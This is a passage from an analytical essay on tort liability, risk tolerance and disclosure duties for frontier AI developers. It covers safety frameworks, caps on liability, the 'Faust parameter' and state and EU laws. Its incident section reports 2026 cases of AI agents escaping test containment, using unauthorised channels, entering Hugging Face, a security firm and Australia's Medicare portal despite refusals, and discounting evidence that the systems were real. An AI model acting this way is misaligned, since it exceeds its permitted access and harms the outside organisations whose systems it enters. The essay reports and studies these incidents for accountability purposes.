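The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 and lead to opposite verdicts. A court could tell which was closer to the truth if it had a long accident record, but a new technology has no such record, so the formula makes the decision look more exact than it is.

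The formula is still useful despite the disagreement, because the high estimate matters more than the low one. If a court thinks the two are equally likely to be right, the average probability is about 0.5% and the expected loss about $50 million, so the precaution is required. It is required as long as the 1% estimate has at least about a one in ten chance of being right. But anyone can produce an alarming number, so the court needs some evidence for the high estimate before giving it even that much weight.

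In a negligence case, the victim has to supply this evidence, but most of it is in the developer's files. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't need to estimate the probability. The developer makes its own estimate before acting and pays if that estimate was too optimistic.

This works only if the developer can pay. A company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than $1 billion, however much harm it does. The $10 million precaution is therefore worth buying to the company only if the probability exceeds 1%, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed most people.

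The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the developer took. Developers would then have to pay for dangerous near misses while they can still be sued, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. The same uncertainty makes the Hand formula hard to use. Weil also proposes strict liability for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance.

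Kierans and colleagues look to nuclear power instead. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, with a similar cap as an incentive to take part. The nuclear scheme would pay victims quickly, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. Victims would bear any losses above the cap unless the government stepped in. A cap therefore does transfer responsibility to society, but only for payment. Nuclear operators must still prevent accidents, and can be liable for harm that intruders cause if security was inadequate.

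### AI agents that entered outside systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, models that can carry out tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents are a useful test because the companies had not intended them and the people affected had not agreed to anything.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that a team at OpenAI had seen important signs in late May, including an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the tests resumed.

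Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Vaughan would take that qualification seriously, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. But staff had already seen agents get around the limits meant to contain them, which was reason enough to pause and investigate. As at Three Mile Island, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

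Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic and an outside company didn't know about a problem that they could have found. Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic says that checking every connection before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

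In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. In September, after a closer analysis and the discovery of a fourth incident, it revised this account and found that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours before, but had not anticipated these cases in its tests. This resembles the hepatitis case, because the company knew about the type of failure but not where it would appear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an open connection does not fully explain the failures.

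Adams's point about ordinary mistakes applies here. People misconfigure computers all the time, usually without hurting anyone. These mistakes did damage because the companies were running agents that could break into other people's systems, so it seems fair for the companies to pay for it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is the kind of responsibility Davis recommends taking.

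None of the victims was harmed as a user of the model involved. One of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents was a security company that the model had no information about. In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal had rejected some of its requests. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the agent "didn’t accept no for an answer". Demand for ChatGPT can't count as consent from the portal's operators, and assumption of risk would be no defence either, since they had not chosen to face the danger.

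The developers also differed in how quickly they told the people affected. The Australian dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and the others from the companies' own reports:

| Affected | Intrusion (2026) | Developer discovered it | Developer told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | By July 21 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 |
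| Three organisations in Anthropic's first report | From April | July 24 | July 27, though one was hard to reach |

A company that could not have foreseen an accident is still responsible for disclosing it promptly. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days between discovering the breach and notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It eventually emailed a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, so it could not look for damage until then.

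The harm in Australia seems to have been small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". A taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence. Ordinary compensation for this harm would be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Weil's proposal is designed for such cases, but applying it would require a court to show how easily the same failure might have done much greater harm.

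## How much risk AI developers may accept, and what they owe the public

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decide for themselves how likely a catastrophe may be before they must stop. They have no outside standard comparable to those that set the load a railway bridge must withstand. They set their own limits in published documents called safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. By late 2025, twelve had done so and six had not.

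### What twelve companies promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and a phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others checked them.

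Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding because it draws on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the benchmark's difficulty explains only part of the low scores.

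The scores were especially poor on risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer says it will not exceed. A complete statement of tolerance would specify how bad an outcome is and how likely it is allowed to be. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

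None of the twelve companies specified the probability of severe harm it would accept. If a company classes a thousand deaths as "severe", its framework doesn't show whether it would tolerate a one in a million chance of them or a one in ten chance.

Almost all of the companies scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input when they set their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums, though neither is a form of public input.

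Stelling and colleagues judged companies' frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. But the frameworks are good evidence about consent, because the public can't have accepted a strict internal limit that nobody outside the company can read.

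### What the newer versions change

The assessment covered a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, drops the unconditional promise. The company describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures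 alone. It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

In exchange, the policy gives the public more information. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks that remain after its precautions and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. The policy's main text still sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and includes no step for consulting the public.

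The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's revision of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. The complaint about broken promises matters for the retention view because, if a company's duty of safety comes partly from its public promises, the company can shrink that duty by rewriting them. Anthropic could answer that a promise it expects to break under competition protects nobody. That is a fair reason not to make such a promise, but a weaker reason to withdraw one that others have relied on.

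In May 2026, OpenAI published the newer of its two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets what it calls emerging legal requirements (OpenAI 2026). The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold for severity than in OpenAI's earlier definition. The company says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm and will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for those levels. It also says that it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders, but does not commit to doing so.

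OpenAI still bases its approach to the most serious risks on the older document, the Preparedness Framework. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and OpenAI's leadership decides. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). One reason was that its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

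Under the newer versions, the public learns more about the risks but gets no say in how much risk is too much.

### What a tolerance looks like in other industries

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list criteria for acceptable risk among the problems that nobody has solved for frontier AI. They contrast this with two older industries:

- **American aviation.** A failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year should then expect a given failure of this kind about once in 20 years.
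- **British nuclear power.** A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant and year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might decide, for instance, that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. This is easier to test than the probability of an attack, but it's only a proxy. The same ability is more dangerous when there are more capable terrorists, and testing the model doesn't measure how many there are.

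Developers also compare their models with baselines such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues call the difference in risk "marginal risk" and warn that it may hide a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. Each increase would be small, but ten 10% increases would multiply the permitted risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

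Some companies explicitly allow for competitors' releases when deciding how much risk to accept. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's newer policy at least requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

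### Who should set the level?

Khlaaf and West complained that technologists had been setting the tolerated level of risk, which they think should be decided by democratic deliberation. They draw on Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. On a societal scale, one person disabled for a year is as bad as 365 people disabled for a day each. On an individual scale, the single person's year is worse, because each further day is worse for that person than the last. Starr thought democracies mix the two scales, while autocracies lean towards the societal one.

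Choosing the mixture is a value choice of the kind Bazelon reserved for the public, and knowing how often a model evades its safeguards is not enough to make it. This is the strongest part of Khlaaf and West's case, and it would hold even if developers were entirely honest and careful.

Their history is somewhat idealized, though. They write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but experts at a public agency adopted the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft, and hardly any voter has heard of it. Aviation does have a regulator that does not sell aircraft and answers to elected politicians. Requiring the same for AI is more modest and realistic than requiring public deliberation about every number.

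Developers can reply that somebody has to decide in the meantime. A company that declines to say how much risk it will tolerate still sets a limit when it chooses which precautions are enough. Developers can also argue that precise limits would be premature. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe.

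AI developers can also point to some evidence of restraint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pauses in training, a model the company held back, and a safety review before each new stage of use. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A company that cared only about demand would not make these sacrifices. But OpenAI chose the safety standards it paused to meet, so its restraint does not answer the objection about who sets them.

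Anthropic's position on that point is closer to Khlaaf and West's than one might expect. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept this risk because many other things also threaten to wipe out humanity, and AI might save people from them.

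With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström is wary of such calculations when the probability is tiny, because decision theorists disagree about how to weigh very small chances of enormous losses. That worry applies much less at 2%, which is about the chance of guessing a card drawn from a full pack.

The number is also far above what regulators accept in other industries. Even spread over ten years, a 2% risk gives each person a 0.2% annual risk of death, 20 times the level British regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant. Aaronson could answer that AI, unlike a nuclear plant, might protect people from extinction. If AI removed a 3% risk from other sources and added 2% of its own, people would be safer overall. This argument depends on an estimate that nobody can check, but its form is sound.

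Häggström's main warning concerns how companies might use such a number. If Sam Altman may take a 2% risk with one model, he can presumably take it again with the next, and other companies can do the same. The risks then accumulate. With an independent 2% chance of catastrophe per release, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
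|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

The chance passes one half at the 35th release. Several companies that each release a few models a year would together reach 35 releases within a few years.

The figure of 50.7% depends heavily on the assumption that the releases are independent, meaning that one release's safety is no evidence about the next. If all 35 depended on a single hidden fact, so that either all of them were catastrophic or none was, the total risk would stay at 2%. If at most one release could be catastrophic, it would be 70%.

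If safe releases are evidence that later ones will be safe, the total risk is lower than a constant 2% per release would imply. Suppose either every release carries a 4% risk or none carries any, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first release then has a 2% risk, but each safe release makes the harmless possibility more likely, and the total risk over 35 releases is about 38%. However, later models are more capable, so a good record with earlier ones may be weak evidence about them. A constant 2% could be too low for the 35th release even if it was too high for the first.

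Aaronson's 2% applied to continued AI development as a whole, not to each model, so Häggström's warning does not refute him. A 2% limit on the total is much stricter than 2% per model, since keeping the combined risk of 35 independent releases at 2% would allow each only about 0.058%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. No single company could enforce the total limit, because its competitors' releases also count toward it.

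Another problem is that a Faust parameter belongs to one person. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk for himself, but he cannot accept it for anyone else. Häggström doesn't reveal his own number, but he says present risks are far above it and estimates them in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

### Whom experts hold responsible

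For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI and who is most exposed to them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

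The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to loss of control, and each expert rated only those they knew about. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the next five years. They also rated seven groups, such as developers, users and governments, from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and responsibility.

| Group | Typical responsibility | Typical vulnerability |
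|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | Not among the highest |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |

AI users were also among the most vulnerable, and the experts assigned them at most moderate responsibility. One participant argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

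Ross and Athanassoulis considered this the worst arrangement, in which the people who decide stand to gain while others may get hurt. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same separation, but mandatory standards, liability and enforcement there press the responsible parties to take care. They consider such mechanisms for AI new or missing.

The experts' answers count against the strong version of the transfer argument, but they do not assign responsibility to engineers alone. The experts gave governments equally high ratings, and societies act through governments. The ratings fit best with responsibility being shared, with ordinary users bearing only a small part.

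The experts' ratings don't show who they think should decide how much risk is acceptable, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert might have given developers a 5 because only they can fix a model, while thinking that a parliament should decide how safe it must be. The question was also about addressing risks, so the answers concern the duty to prevent harm, not blame or compensation. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, and more data cannot settle normative disagreement.

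The probabilities need more caution. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than the extinction in Aaronson's parameter. The participants were AI risk specialists without a proven forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. Adding the 18 figures would also be a mistake, because the same disaster could fall under several headings.

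### What the law requires

If developers hold most of the responsibility and knowledge, one would expect the law to make them share what they know, and the main AI safety laws roughly do. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (2026) compares the American state laws, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the Illinois audits, and Stelling and colleagues describe the Californian and European rules on frameworks.

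- **California (SB 53).** Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, and a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.
- **New York (RAISE Act).** From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
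- **Illinois (SB 315).** A similar law takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.
- **European Union (AI Act).** Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks" must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

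A big developer with $20 billion in annual turnover risks a penalty of up to $600 million in the EU but $1 million for a violation in California, about half an hour's turnover.

Another weakness of California's approach is that a company that promises little in its framework has little to violate. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds and then removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The researchers also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague commitments make that harder to determine.

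The main duties in these laws all assume that the developer knows more than the public. If anyone could see how a company tests its models, the law would not need to make it publish a framework. Incident reports are useful because outsiders may not notice an incident, as with the Medicare breach in Australia, though that breach may have been too small to count as a critical incident under the American laws. Whistleblower protection assumes that employees know things their employer might hide, and an audit assumes that the employer's own account is not enough.

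Public demand for a product reduces none of the duties listed here. It can even bring a company under New York's law, which applies once the company's revenue passes a threshold. Strict liability differs in that common use of a technology can reduce what its suppliers owe.

Public demand can still influence the standard indirectly. Voters elect the legislators who write these laws, and a legislature could decide to accept more risk to get AI sooner. Demand also affects the companies' own reasoning, because Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and a popular model has more benefits to count. The state laws largely leave that weighing to the developer. California requires a company to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, but does not limit how likely a catastrophe may be. In the EU, a public authority can at least reject the company's judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

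### What outside evaluators can see

Independent evaluators can narrow the gap in knowledge without waiting for a regulator. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly unredacted risk report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. A full review is mandatory only when a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

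Outside evaluators have since gained more access. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but has no veto. "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is a considerable change from the earlier assessment by Stelling and colleagues, in which all twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside findings.

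An evaluator who finds that a company has underestimated a danger can tell the public, which may embarrass the company into stopping. Evaluators can also make the company's estimate more trustworthy, but somebody else has to decide how much danger the public should bear, because evaluators have no authority to do so.

### What each position would require of a developer

Suppose a developer is about to release a powerful model. Its tests found nothing alarming, but every earlier model did something that nobody had predicted. The three positions give it different duties:

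| | Transfer view | Retention view | Conditional sharing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the tolerated risk?** | Society, through its demand | Demand does not settle it; the developer must justify the risk | A legitimate public body, using the developer's information |
| **Before release** | Take the required precautions and reveal known dangers | Also search for unknown dangers, and hold the model back without a good case for its safety | Also obtain approval, release in stages and keep the ability to stop |
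| **After an unforeseen failure** | Fix it; society bears the remaining loss | Stop, investigate, explain and repair | The same, with compensation arranged in advance |
| **If customers want it sooner** | A reason to release it | No reason to do less | A reason to ask the public body to reconsider |

Under the transfer view, the developer seems to owe the least, but how much it owes depends on what counts as "required precautions". If the developer writes its own requirements, it can turn almost any danger into residual risk by requiring little of itself. Anyone who sincerely holds this view should therefore want a public authority to write the requirements. They should also want the developer to publish its doubts, since a society cannot choose to accept a risk it has not heard about.

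On the retention view, it is hard to know when a developer has done enough. A developer could test forever without anticipating every failure, so its duty must be to prepare for surprises, as Zellentin described. OpenAI, for example, says it treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and has applied stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

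The conditional sharing view adds van de Poel's conditions, including approval by a democratically legitimate body. In most places no public body has approved a level of risk for frontier AI, and polls cannot replace that approval. Until one does, the developer cannot say under this view that society shares responsibility because it accepted the risk. The developer has all the duties it would have under the retention view, plus a duty to help bring about a public decision that might go against it.

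That would require the developer to publish something more definite than "acceptable levels". For example, it could estimate a 0.01% to 1% chance that this model will contribute to more than 50 deaths within a year, explain why the range is so wide, and describe what would make it withdraw the model. A regulator could then reply that 1% is too high.
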